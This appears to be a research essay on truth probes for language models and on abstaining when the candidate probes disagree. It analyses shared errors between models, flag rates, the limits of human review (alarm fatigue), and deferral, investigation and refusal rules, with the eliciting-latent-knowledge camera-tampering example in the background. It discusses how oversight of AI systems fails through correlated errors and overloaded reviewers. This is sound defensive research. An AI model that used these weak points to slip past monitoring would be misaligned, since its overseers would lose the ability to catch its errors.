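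Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after adjusting for company and, where the data allowed, architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that instruction tuning strengthens the trend. If the trend continues, agreement between models will become less informative as they improve, although they should also make fewer errors.

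Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for other models. Every judge they tested overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The effect was largest for models from the judge's own company or family. A developer who treats unanimous answers as correct likewise risks accepting mistakes that all the candidates share.

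These measurements cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often both are wrong. They are also uninformative for yes/no questions, where two wrong answers always match. For truth probes, the important quantity is how often all the candidates are wrong at once.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of 15 models, comes closer to measuring this. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

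This result is poor for voting but better for abstaining on disagreement. All 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of questions, while the majority vote was wrong on 15.7%. On about 90% of the questions that the vote got wrong, at least one model had the right answer, so a rule requiring unanimity would have withheld the wrong one. The rule would also have withheld many correct answers, since a single weak model is enough to trigger it. Even so, 1.6% is far more than the roughly 0.003% expected if 15 models each got half the questions wrong independently.

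### Why probes on one model may share more errors

Probes on a single model probably share more errors than separate models do, though this conclusion comes from reasoning rather than measurement. If the model produces the same activations for a true statement and a false one, every probe gives both statements the same score, and no combination of probes can classify both correctly. A second model might produce different activations for the two statements.

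Findings about separate models also suggest that probes on one model will tend to share errors. In the larger of the two leaderboard datasets, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture by about 8. Probes on one model share both, along with the model's training data and weights. The reward models that differed in pretraining also did better as a group than those that differed only in fine-tuning. Probes on one model differ even less, because they have no separate fine-tuning.

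One reasonable objection is that developers look for candidates that track different things, and two probes on one model can disagree sharply, as Jayabahu's did on the rival trials. The argument that probes on one model will be wrong together seems strong when the model has learned something false, but much weaker when the mistake is about which feature a probe has found. A direct test would compare three probes on one model with one probe on each of three models. If the individual probes were equally accurate, the test could show whether the probes sharing a model were more often unanimously wrong.

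### Making the candidates more varied

Developers could try to make the candidates fail on different questions. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) distinguishes between letting software teams work however they like and forcing them to use different methods, such as different programming languages. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which generalizes Eckhardt and Lee's model, shows that using diverse methods makes joint failures less likely. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* adds that forced diversity could in theory make joint failures even less likely than they would be if the versions failed independently.

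For example, suppose half of all questions are about medicine and half are about physics. One probe gets 20% of the medical questions wrong and none of the physics questions, and another has the opposite pattern. Each has an overall error rate of 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions, but they are never both wrong. If both probes instead got 20% of the medical questions wrong and none of the physics questions, and their errors were independent within medicine, both would be wrong on 2% of all questions.

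For truth probes, forced diversity could mean using different layers, prompts, training topics or search methods. This could reveal that a search of one layer had missed the right feature, or that a probe had learned the wrong one from its training set. It would not correct a false belief that the model had learned from its training text, because all the probes would still read the same model. Another drawback is that a method that produces weaker probes will create more disagreement.

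A related approach is to vary the question instead of the probe. Researchers reran the programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment on slightly altered versions of inputs that had caused failures. Littlewood and colleagues report that the chance of a program failing again ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the fault. Rewording a question could likewise expose an error that depends on a particular phrase, but an error about the cause of ulcers would probably persist however the question was worded.

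### Using probes on different models

Probes on different models provide stronger protection. Developers can compare the probes' probabilities for the same question without matching up the models' activations. If the probes disagree, one model may have misread the question or had an unusual flaw in its training, or the search may have missed the right feature in one model but found it in another.

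The models should differ in as many ways as possible. Kim and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 90B, which processes images as well as text, gave the same wrong answer as the text-only Llama 3.1 70B on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so a common falsehood in that text could mislead all of them. Adding an older or weaker model might increase variety, but on a question that only the strongest model can answer, it would do little except flag a disagreement.

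### Planting questions with known answers

Developers could also measure the rate of unanimous error by mixing in questions whose answers they know but have not used to train or select the candidates. They cannot reuse the 9,000 checkable questions from the running example, because candidates survived only if they answered all of those correctly. A single new question that every candidate gets wrong would show that no candidate on the list is perfect, provided that the developers' answer is right.

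Some planted questions could imitate particular failures. To test for missing knowledge, developers could ask about events after the model's training data ended. In the diamond example, they could stage camera tampering and record what really happened. To test for errors inherited from labelers, they could have non-experts label the questions used to select the candidates, then plant questions that only experts can answer. If the remaining candidates agreed with the non-experts' mistakes, that would suggest the labels had removed the better candidates.

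The number of questions needed depends on how low an error rate the developers want to establish. If 300 planted questions produce no unanimous error, the developers can be about 95% confident that the rate on similar questions is below 1%. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 tests without a failure, and ten times as many for 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures where the required failure rates are extremely low.

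These calculations also assume that the planted questions resemble the ones the system will face. A frontier question differs because nobody knows its answer, and it may be unanswered because people share a misconception about it. Developers in 1970 could have planted thousands of medical questions and found very few unanimous errors. But if they had included one about the cause of ulcers, their answer key would have contained the same mistake as the candidates.

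## How often flags would fire, and how many errors each prevents

If one of the candidates is always right, abstaining on disagreement prevents every error. But each flag withholds an answer or takes up someone's time, so the strategy's usefulness also depends on how many flags there are and how many of them stop a wrong answer. Direct measurements of either number don't seem to exist for truth-like features, so any estimate has to start from assumptions.

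### Flag rates in the running example

The system in the running example faces 9,000 checkable questions and 1,000 frontier questions. Four assumptions are enough to estimate the number of flags:

1. One candidate is right about every question.
2. On frontier questions, each of the other candidates is right half the time, as if it flipped a coin, and the flips are independent.
3. All the candidates are confident on frontier questions, so the system flags a frontier question exactly when their yes/no answers differ.
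4. The candidates' scores differ by more than the threshold on 2% of checkable questions, however many candidates there are.

The last assumption is plausible even though the surviving candidates all answer every checkable question correctly, because their scores can still differ by more than the threshold. For example, scores of 0.95 and 0.60 both mean "yes", but they differ by 0.35, which exceeds a threshold of 0.3. Developers can keep the flag rate at 2% by recalculating the threshold for each number of candidates. That rate produces 0.02 × 9,000 = 180 flags, all of them false alarms.

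A frontier question avoids a flag only if every coin-flipping candidate happens to match the correct one. With k candidates in total, the chance of this is (1/2)^(k−1), so

frontier flag rate = 1 − (1/2)^(k−1)

| Candidates | Frontier flag rate | Frontier flags | All flags per 10,000 questions | Frontier questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 500 | 680 | 500 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 875 | 1,055 | 125 |
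| 8 | 99.2% | 992 | 1,172 | 8 |

The frontier flag rates would be the same if every candidate's outputs were coin flips and none of the candidates was correct. A developer therefore can't use the flag rate to tell whether the correct candidate is on the list.

The third assumption fails for the pair Burns had in mind, because the human-belief feature stays near 0.50 on frontier questions. A limit of 0.3 could then flag nearly all of those questions, even with only two candidates.

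### When the other candidates are often right, or alike

A coin flip is a reasonable model for a feature unrelated to truth, such as the political-leaning feature in Canavan and colleagues' fact-checking data. It probably understates the accuracy of a feature that tracks informed opinion, since informed people guess right about many things they cannot yet verify. If each of the other k − 1 candidates is independently right with probability a, the flag rate is 1 − a^(k−1).

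The candidates may also be similar to one another. Suppose all the imperfect candidates give the same answer on 80% of frontier questions and answer independently on the rest. The table shows the frontier flag rate with and without this overlap.

| Imperfect candidates | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 50% of the time, independent | 50% | 87.5% | 99.2% |
| Right 50% of the time, same answer on 80% of questions | 50% | 57.5% | 59.8% |
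| Right 90% of the time, independent | 10% | 27.1% | 52.2% |
| Right 90% of the time, same answer on 80% of questions | 10% | 13.4% | 18.4% |

In the last row, eight candidates would produce 184 frontier flags and 364 in total, compared with 1,172 under the original assumptions. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to an unknown quantity.

If one candidate is always right, the flag rate is at least the worst candidate's error rate and at most the sum of all the candidates' error rates, whether or not their errors are independent. For example, if the other seven candidates each err on 10% of questions, flags will fire on between 10% and 70% of questions.

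*Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2015) uses a similar bound for infinite lists. If every hypothesis on the list differs from the best one on at most a share r of questions, the flag rate is at most θ × r, where θ is called the disagreement coefficient. For linear boundaries through the origin and data spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the paper cites a θ of at most √d, which is 64 for 4,096 dimensions. Keeping every probe that differs from the best on up to 0.1% of questions could therefore flag up to 6.4% of them. The bound applies only to questions from the distribution used to measure r, so it gives no limit for frontier questions.

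A candidate can also do worse than a coin flip. One of the two probes in Jayabahu's game ranked the rival trials in nearly the reverse of the true order. A candidate that did this on frontier questions would cause a flag on almost every one.

### Flags per prevented error

The number of flags is not very informative unless we also know how many errors they prevent, which depends on what the developer would have done without them. Suppose one of two candidates is always right and the other is wrong on a share e of frontier questions. They disagree exactly when the second one is wrong, so the flag rate is e.

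The alternative is to choose one candidate and follow it everywhere. If the developer chooses the correct one with probability p, the expected error rate is

p × 0 + (1 − p) × e = (1 − p)e

Abstaining on disagreement reduces this to zero. The number of flags per prevented error is therefore

e / ((1 − p)e) = 1 / (1 − p)

Abstention prevents fewer errors per flag when the developer is better at choosing the right candidate. A developer with no idea which candidate is right has p = 0.5, and abstention prevents one error for every two flags. At p = 0.9 it prevents one for every ten flags, and at p = 0.99 one for every hundred.

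For example, if e is 40% and p is 0.9, the system flags 400 of the 1,000 frontier questions. Following the chosen candidate on those questions would give, on average, 360 correct answers and 40 wrong ones. Abstaining avoids the 40 wrong answers but loses the 360 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a withheld one.

The error rate e cancels out of the formula, but it affects the number of flags per prevented error once we include the 180 false alarms on checkable questions. With e at 40%, there are 580 flags for 40 prevented errors, or 14.5 flags per prevented error. With e at 5%, there are 230 flags for 5 prevented errors, or 46 per prevented error. Developers could avoid these false alarms by not flagging questions whose answers people can easily check.

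Adding candidates usually increases the number of flags per prevented error. If seven of eight candidates give random true-or-false answers, a developer who chooses the correct candidate 90% of the time would see about 20 flags per prevented error. But choosing correctly is harder among eight candidates than between two, and a developer who picked at random would see only about 2.3 flags per prevented error.

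The least certain quantity here is p. A developer who applied Burns's test and trusted the feature that stays confident on superhuman questions might feel 90% sure of the result, but that figure would have no track record behind it. Nobody has yet used the test on a superhuman model and then found out whether the feature it selected was the right one.

### What the average conceals

In this example, the average of 40 errors is misleading. The developer makes one choice and applies it to every question, so there is a 90% chance of no errors and a 10% chance of 400. If each of the 1,000 answers instead had an independent 4% chance of being wrong, the total would be between about 28 and 52 in 95% of cases.

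This does not average out over more questions. Over 100,000 frontier questions, the developer would make either no errors or 40,000. Using the same method to choose a candidate in many models may not help much either, since a flaw in the method could lead to the wrong choice in all of them.

The figure of ten flags per prevented error is the same kind of average. In nine cases out of ten, the developer would have chosen the correct candidate anyway, so the 400 flags prevent no errors. In the tenth case, every flag prevents one.

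The errors would also be hard to notice and would fall on important questions. A human-belief feature is wrong when people would be wrong, so its mistakes would seem plausible to them. In the diamond example, questions about thefts with skillful camera tampering might be a tiny share of the total, so e could be low even if the human simulator failed on every question that mattered. A thief who discovered the weakness could also exploit it repeatedly.

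For these reasons, the expected number of errors probably understates the value of abstaining. A developer who would accept 40 scattered mistakes might reasonably refuse a 10% chance of 400 connected ones. But this argument weakens as the chance of choosing wrongly falls. At p = 0.999, the flags would protect against a one-in-a-thousand event, and the effort would probably be better spent on other risks.

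### When few questions are dangerous

Many disagreements are harmless. A question counts as dangerous here if, without a flag, the system would give a wrong answer that causes serious harm. If 1% of questions are dangerous and the system flags 90% of those, the share of flags that fall on dangerous questions depends mostly on how often the system flags the other 99%.

Out of 10,000 questions, 100 are dangerous and the system flags 90 of them. If it also flags half of the 9,900 harmless ones, that adds 4,950 false alarms, and the share of real flags is

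90 / (90 + 4,950) ≈ 1.8%

With a false-alarm rate of 2%, there are 198 false alarms, and the share is

90 / (90 + 198) ≈ 31%

These false-alarm rates match the running example's flag rates for two candidates on frontier and checkable questions. A reviewer would have to check an average of 56 flags to find each dangerous frontier question, and about three to find each dangerous checkable question.

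Catching more of the dangerous questions would barely raise the share of flags that are real. If the system flagged all 100, that share would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0% in the first case and from 31% to 34% in the second. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9%. If only 0.1% of questions were dangerous, 4% of flags would be real at a 2% false-alarm rate.

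Flags can be useful even when a low share of them are real. In both cases, only 10 dangerous questions remain unflagged. They make up about 0.2% of the unflagged questions in the first case and 0.1% in the second, compared with 1% of all questions originally. If the system refuses every flagged question, the share of real flags affects only how many useful answers it withholds. The share matters more if people have to examine the flags.

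### How many flags people can examine

If reviewers can carefully examine 200 flags for every 10,000 questions, chosen at random, they would find about 63 dangerous questions with the 2% false-alarm rate, but only between three and four with the 50% rate. If they ignored the flags and examined 200 random questions, they would find two, only one or two fewer than with the 50% rate.

Recent evidence from software companies suggests that careful attention is hard to expand. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double each engineer's output with AI tools. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

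The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Automated reviews covered much of the rest, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

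This study covered one company and measured growing volume, not false alarms. Lighter review also did no obvious damage, since the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues caution that such measures miss many defects. The relevant finding for truth-like features is probably that each reviewer did about as much careful work as before, regardless of how many changes arrived. If people reviewing flags behave the same way, doubling the number of flags would roughly halve the share that anyone examines properly.

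Answers to frontier research questions may take much longer to check than code. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Many run to more than 100 pages. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Mathematicians will probably need years to work out exactly what the model achieved, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

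In the first days, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his specialty and considered only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician found it overwhelming just to read the roughly 40-page list of summaries. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and revised 14 others. A single sign error caused all three withdrawals. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, it invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on.

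The release is similar in size to the set of 500 to 992 frontier flags in the running example, but its papers were not selected for probe disagreement. Mathematics is an unusually favorable case because computers can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. About 42% of the main results had such a proof when Techno-Science published *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Developers could use such checks to clear some flags with little human time.

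Automated checks also create some reviewing work. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean version and found that they did not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's. Most frontier questions outside mathematics, such as whether a new drug is safe over twenty years, have no equivalent check.

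### How reviewers respond to frequent false alarms

The calculations so far assume that reviewers take every flag they examine equally seriously. People who work with frequent false alarms often stop taking each alarm seriously, which is known as alarm fatigue. Hospital staff, for example, hear many monitor alarms that need no action and may respond slowly to one that does.

In one simple model, people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms turn out to be real. Psychologists call similar behavior in other tasks probability matching. With a 50% false-alarm rate, reviewers would then investigate 1.8% of the 5,040 flags, or about 90, and find one or two dangerous questions. With a 2% rate, they would investigate 31% of the 288 flags, again about 90, but find about 28 dangerous questions. The model is crude, and reviewers who know that a missed flag could be catastrophic may be more careful.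 Still, it shows how false alarms could cause harm even if reviewers had unlimited time.

Alarm fatigue might be particularly severe for disagreement flags, because reviewers find out whether a flag was right only when the question is checkable. In the running example, all 180 flags on checkable questions are false alarms. The flags on frontier questions may often be real, but no one finds out. Reviewers might therefore reasonably conclude that the flags are worthless.

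Developers could reduce this problem by putting the two kinds of question in separate queues, or by not flagging checkable questions. Planted questions would also help, because reviewers would sometimes see a flag that prevented an error. Each planted question takes some of the reviewers' limited time but also shows developers whether reviewers are still paying attention.

### Whether the remaining answers are useful

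A more basic objection is that a system that abstains on most frontier questions loses the benefit of superhuman knowledge. In the eight-candidate example, the system answers 8,828 of 10,000 questions, so its coverage is 88%, but people could have answered 8,820 of those themselves. Developers who want to know whether the system is useful should therefore report coverage separately for frontier questions, where it is 0.8%.

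The objection is even stronger than this figure suggests. If a human-belief feature is among the candidates, the system answers only when that feature agrees with the others. It can never correct a belief that people hold confidently, because the disagreement would trigger a flag. At most, it can make people more confident in a view they already lean towards. For example, if the human-belief feature gives 0.70 and the model's belief gives 0.95, the gap is within a limit of 0.3, and people learn that their tentative view is probably right. This has some value, but far less than people hope to get from a superhuman system. In the ulcer example, a model that had worked out the bacterial cause before doctors did would have disagreed with the human-belief feature, and the system would have withheld the discovery.

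Wiener and El-Yaniv call perfect accuracy "vacuous" if a system achieves it by always abstaining, and a system that answers eight frontier questions in a thousand abstains almost always. Users who get no answer may also turn to a competing system that answers everything and has no safeguards, in which case abstaining would not have prevented the error.

One reply is that an answer people cannot understand may be worth less than it seems. Mathematicians believe the Navier-Stokes proof is correct, but NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that they have so far learned very little from the dense 166-page manuscript. A probe's bare "yes" would have taught them even less. This reply works well for mathematics, where understanding is much of the goal, but it is much weaker for medicine, where an effective drug helps patients whether or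 not anyone understands why it works.

A flag can be useful even without an answer. When the model's belief conflicts with a human-belief feature, the flag identifies a question on which the model may contain information that people lack. A flag on the cause of ulcers would have given doctors in 1970 a reason to investigate. People could use the flags as a list of research topics, and each one they resolved could rule out a wrong candidate feature and so reduce the number of later flags. But this depends on people having the capacity to investigate. A list of 50 questions might be very valuable, but a list of 992 out of 1,000 would hardly narrow the search.

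The objection therefore seems strongest when there are many candidates that behave almost independently, because the system then answers almost no frontier questions and its flags don't single out particular ones. It is much weaker when there are two or three candidates and the imperfect ones are usually right. With two candidates and a 5% error rate, the system would answer 950 of the 1,000 frontier questions, and reviewers could plausibly examine the other 50.

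## What to do with a flagged question: defer, investigate or refuse

When a system flags a question, its operators can pass the question to someone else, look for new evidence or decline to answer. The oldest rule for deciding when to abstain assigns every abstention the same penalty, whichever option the operators choose.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow developed the rule in 1957 and 1970, originally for machines that read printed characters. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the modern form. The system calculates the expected loss of its best answer and abstains if that loss exceeds the cost of abstaining. If every wrong answer costs the same, it should abstain when

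probability of error > cost of a flag / cost of an error

Suppose an error carries a loss of 100 and a flag a loss of 10, so the system should abstain when the chance of error is above 10%. Two candidates give opposite answers to a question, both with high confidence, and the developer thinks the first is right with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The best answer is the first candidate's, and its expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20. This is more than the loss from a flag, so the system should abstain. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, the expected loss would be 5 and the system should answer.

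This matches the earlier count of flags per prevented error. If a developer is 90% likely to choose the right candidate, preventing one error takes ten flags, which together cost 100, the same as the error.

Unlike a plain disagreement flag, Chow's rule allows an answer when the candidates disagree if the dissenting candidate is unlikely enough to be right, as the second set of weights shows. It also flags some questions on which the candidates agree. If both give a probability of 0.85, for example, the expected loss is 15, so the system should abstain. For the pair (0.95, 0.50), weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give an average probability of 0.86 and an expected loss of 14, so the system should abstain here too. For this pair, it should answer only if the first candidate's weight is at least 0.89.

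### The missing weights

The trusted labels cannot supply these weights. Under Bayes' rule, a candidate's weight after seeing the labels is proportional to its earlier weight multiplied by the probability it gave to those labels. If the surviving candidates were equally confident on the checkable questions, the labels would multiply every weight by the same factor, so a developer who began with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would keep them. Differences in confidence would change the weights a little, but only in favor of candidates that were better calibrated on questions people can already check.

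The weights must therefore come from another argument, such as Burns's test of which feature stays confident on superhuman questions. Small differences in how much a developer trusts that argument can reverse the decision. If the developer can say only that the first candidate's weight is between 0.7 and 0.97, the expected loss is between 3 and 30. Under Chow's rule, the model should answer if the loss is 3 and abstain if it is 30.

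El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error strategy needs no weights because it in effect treats an error as infinitely bad, so any possible disagreement is enough to flag a question. Worst-case rules can also work without weights.

### Ranking questions instead of pricing flags

Developers can find it hard to weigh flags against errors, for example when errors harm patients and flags use up reviewers' hours. Selective classification avoids this problem. The developer either sets a maximum error rate and has the system answer as many questions as possible, or sets the share of questions to be answered and minimizes the error rate. Franc and colleagues prove that both versions lead to the same strategy as Chow's rule. The system answers questions whose expected loss is below a threshold, choosing at random among those tied at the threshold if necessary.

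This makes the missing weights less of a problem, because the system needs only the order of the questions. With two confident candidates, the questions on which they agree come first, whatever the weights. With three or more, the order depends on the weights again. If candidate B is more likely to be right than candidate C, a question on which only B disagrees with the others is riskier than one on which only C does, but the labels do not determine which candidate is more likely to be right.

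A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate among answered questions changes as the system answers more questions. In the earlier example, two candidates disagree on 400 of 1,000 frontier questions, one candidate is always right, and the developer follows that candidate with probability 0.9. The system first answers the 600 questions on which the candidates agree.

| Coverage | Average error rate | If the choice was right | If the choice was wrong |
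|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 0% | 25% |
| 100% | 4% | 0% | 40% |

The average column combines the two outcomes to its right, but only one of them will occur. A curve measured on the checkable questions would be flat at zero, so it would not show which one.

### Why real systems fall short of the ideal curve

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If a model has accuracy a when it answers everything, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is

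1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

A model that is right 80% of the time could in principle answer 80% of questions without error by withholding only wrong answers. At 90% coverage, its best possible accuracy would be 0.8 / 0.9, or 89%. The system in an earlier example got 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and still had 70 errors after withholding 300 answers. Its accuracy at 70% coverage was 90%, 10 percentage points short of the ideal.

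Rabanser and Papernot trace this gap to five causes. Some questions have answers that nobody could reliably predict from the input. The classifier may be too simple, its confidence scores may rank questions in the wrong order, and there may be too little data to set the threshold accurately. The last cause combines imperfect training with changes in the kind of question asked.

The order of the scores matters most for probes. Recalibration that preserves this order makes the scores match actual accuracy more closely, but it cannot change which answers a system withholds at a given coverage. In tests on photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap more than any other method tested. Averaging five fine-tuned copies of a small language model,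 Gemma 3 4B, had the same result in a preliminary experiment.

This is mildly encouraging for disagreement flags, since it suggests that several classifiers together provide information about errors that one classifier's confidence does not. However, these ensembles ranked answers by average confidence, not by disagreement. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 abstention methods on 44 image and tabular datasets and found no clear winner. One method abstains when an ensemble's outputs are too uncertain or spread out, but Pugnana, Perini and colleagues note that relating such spread to correctness is not straightforward.

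More worryingly, Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap widened on unfamiliar data, both when they corrupted the photographs and when a cancer detector received tissue images from a different hospital. Frontier questions also differ from the training questions, so a system may rank them much worse than it ranks checkable ones.

To test the order of the scores, the same paper proposes training a second model to predict when the first one is wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the first model's own confidence does, the order can be improved. But training it requires examples of mistakes, and the surviving candidates have made none on the checkable questions.

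### Deferring to a better judge

Chow uses a single penalty for flagging a question, which doesn't account for what happens next. In practice, deferral requires a better judge than the system, investigation requires a test for which the candidate features predict different outcomes, and refusal requires a safe default.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a decision-maker it does not control. The penalty for passing depends on how well the decision-maker would do on that question. In one of the paper's examples, a model is poor at recognizing a type of melanoma that lacks pigment. The model should still answer, despite its uncertainty, if the doctor is even worse at recognizing this type, but it should more readily pass the doctor cases of another disease that the doctor knows well.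 *Predict Responsibly* shows that a fixed penalty for flagging is the special case in which the decision-maker's expected loss is the same on every question.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best policy when all errors cost the same and the expert is free. The system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. They also allow for a charge each time the system consults the expert. With an error cost of 100 and a charge of 10, the system should defer if

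100 × (1 − e) + 10 < 100 × (1 − q)

where e is the probability that the expert is right and q is the probability that the system's best answer is right. In the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, q is 0.8 and answering has an expected loss of 20. A specialist who is right 95% of the time brings the total to 5 + 10 = 15, so the system should defer. With a specialist who is right 85% of the time, the total is 25 and the system should answer.

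Mozannar and Sontag also argue that developers should train the classifier and the deferral rule together. In their example, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and a simple classifier cannot fit both groups. A classifier trained alone on all the cases does badly on both. If it is trained with the deferral rule, the larger group goes to the expert and the classifier only has to fit the smaller one. Later work, reviewed in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), extends the approach to several experts.

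*Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) gives a clear example of deferral, a self-driving car that returns control to its driver. Deferring makes sense if the driver is alert, can see the road and has time to react. For truth-like features, the equivalent might be referring a question about an unpublished experiment to the laboratory that ran it.

### Why deferral fails on most frontier questions

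On frontier questions, there may be no better judge to defer to. Suppose a reviewer is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. This figure is an assumption, because no study could have measured reviewers' accuracy on questions whose answers nobody knows, but it follows Burns's expectation that people will have no idea about the answers to superhuman questions. Deferring then has an expected loss of 60, with 50 from wrong answers and 10 from the review itself. That is three times the loss from following the likelier candidate and 10 more than the loss from answering with a coin flip.

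Reviewers who share a misconception would do worse than chance on questions about it. If a system in 1970 had flagged a question about the cause of stomach ulcers and passed it to a specialist, the specialist would probably have confirmed the wrong theory.

Deferring to a human reviewer can also amount to choosing one of the candidates. Suppose a question is flagged because a human-belief feature disagrees with the model's belief. A reviewer with no new information will tend to give the same answer as the human-belief feature, so a developer who sends every such question to a reviewer has in effect chosen that feature, with the added cost of paying reviewers.

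Training a deferral rule has a similar problem. Mozannar and Sontag's method learns from examples that include the input, the true answer and the expert's answer, but frontier questions have no known true answers. Developers could train the rule on checkable questions instead, but people are good at those by definition. The rule would then defer to reviewers too often on frontier questions, because reviewers were nearly always right in the training examples.

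Madras and colleagues assume that the decision-maker has information that the model lacks. That assumption is reasonable for a doctor who can examine the patient, and it could hold for some frontier questions. Before deferring to a reviewer, a developer should probably require evidence that the reviewer has such information, for example a record of predicting results that later became known.

### Investigating where the candidates make different predictions

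An investigation can succeed even if nobody is a better judge than the system, because it produces new evidence. Suppose that in 1970 one candidate had classified "bacteria cause ulcers" as true and another had classified "stress and acid cause ulcers" as true. Treating patients with a drug that reduces acid would not have shown which was right, since both theories allow for some relief. A trial of antibiotics would have, because only the bacterial theory predicts that killing the bacteria prevents ulcers from returning.

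The same condition applies to the diamond in the vault. If one candidate indicates that the diamond is there and another that it is gone, checking the camera again is useless, because the video would show a diamond in either case. Sending someone to pick up the diamond would distinguish between the two candidates.

A developer should pay at most 10 for a conclusive test that settles only one question, because refusing that question costs 10. But if two candidates disagree on 400 frontier questions and one of them is always right, a conclusive test on any of the 400 shows which candidate is right and so settles them all. Refusing all 400 would cost 4,000, so the test is worth up to 4,000. This is the main advantage of investigating over deferring or refusing. If neither candidate is always right, though, a test may settle only the question it addresses.

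Real tests are less conclusive. Suppose a test favors the right candidate 90% of the time, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A result in favor of the first candidate raises its weight to

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.97

The expected loss falls to about 3, so the system can answer. The opposite result lowers the first candidate's weight to about 0.31, so the system should keep abstaining.

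Repeated tests also make the missing weights matter less. Each favorable result multiplies the odds on a candidate by 9, so three independent ones multiply them by 729. A developer who began with a weight of 0.2 on that candidate would end above 0.99. Three trials with the same design flaw would not be independent, so their results could not be multiplied this way.

Investigation is also the only response that reliably produces a label. In Cortes and colleagues' framework, the learner sees the label after predicting but not after abstaining, which is the reverse of the "Knows What It Knows" framework. On a frontier question, neither answering nor abstaining produces a label unless someone investigates.

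Investigation and deferral can overlap. Pugnana and colleagues describe bankers who, when unsure about a loan, either ask for more financial documents or consult an outside expert. If the documents would look the same for a sound loan and a bad one, only the expert could help.

### Refusing when nothing bad happens without an answer

Refusal requires neither a judge nor a test, but giving no answer must have an acceptable outcome. Suppose an AI agent asks whether a downloaded program is safe to run and the candidates disagree. If the system refuses and the agent does not run the program, the computer stays as it was. This causes a delay, but someone can still run the program later. The railway signals that turned red when two programs disagreed worked the same way, since a stopped train is usually safe.

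Refusal can be harmful when waiting is dangerous. Suppose a patient has symptoms of meningitis. The first candidate, with a weight of 0.8, indicates a viral cause, and the second, with a weight of 0.2, indicates a bacterial one. Bacterial meningitis can kill within a day without antibiotics, while a short course of unnecessary antibiotics does little harm. We therefore assign a loss of 100 to leaving bacterial meningitis untreated and a loss of 2 to giving antibiotics unnecessarily. If refusing means that the patient gets no treatment, its expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20, compared with 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for giving antibiotics.

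The general form of Chow's rule, which allows different penalties for different errors, would favor antibiotics here even though they are unnecessary according to the likelier candidate. A fixed penalty of 10 for flagging would be misleading because it ignores any harm to the patient after the flag. Doctors can also treat while they investigate, by starting antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive.

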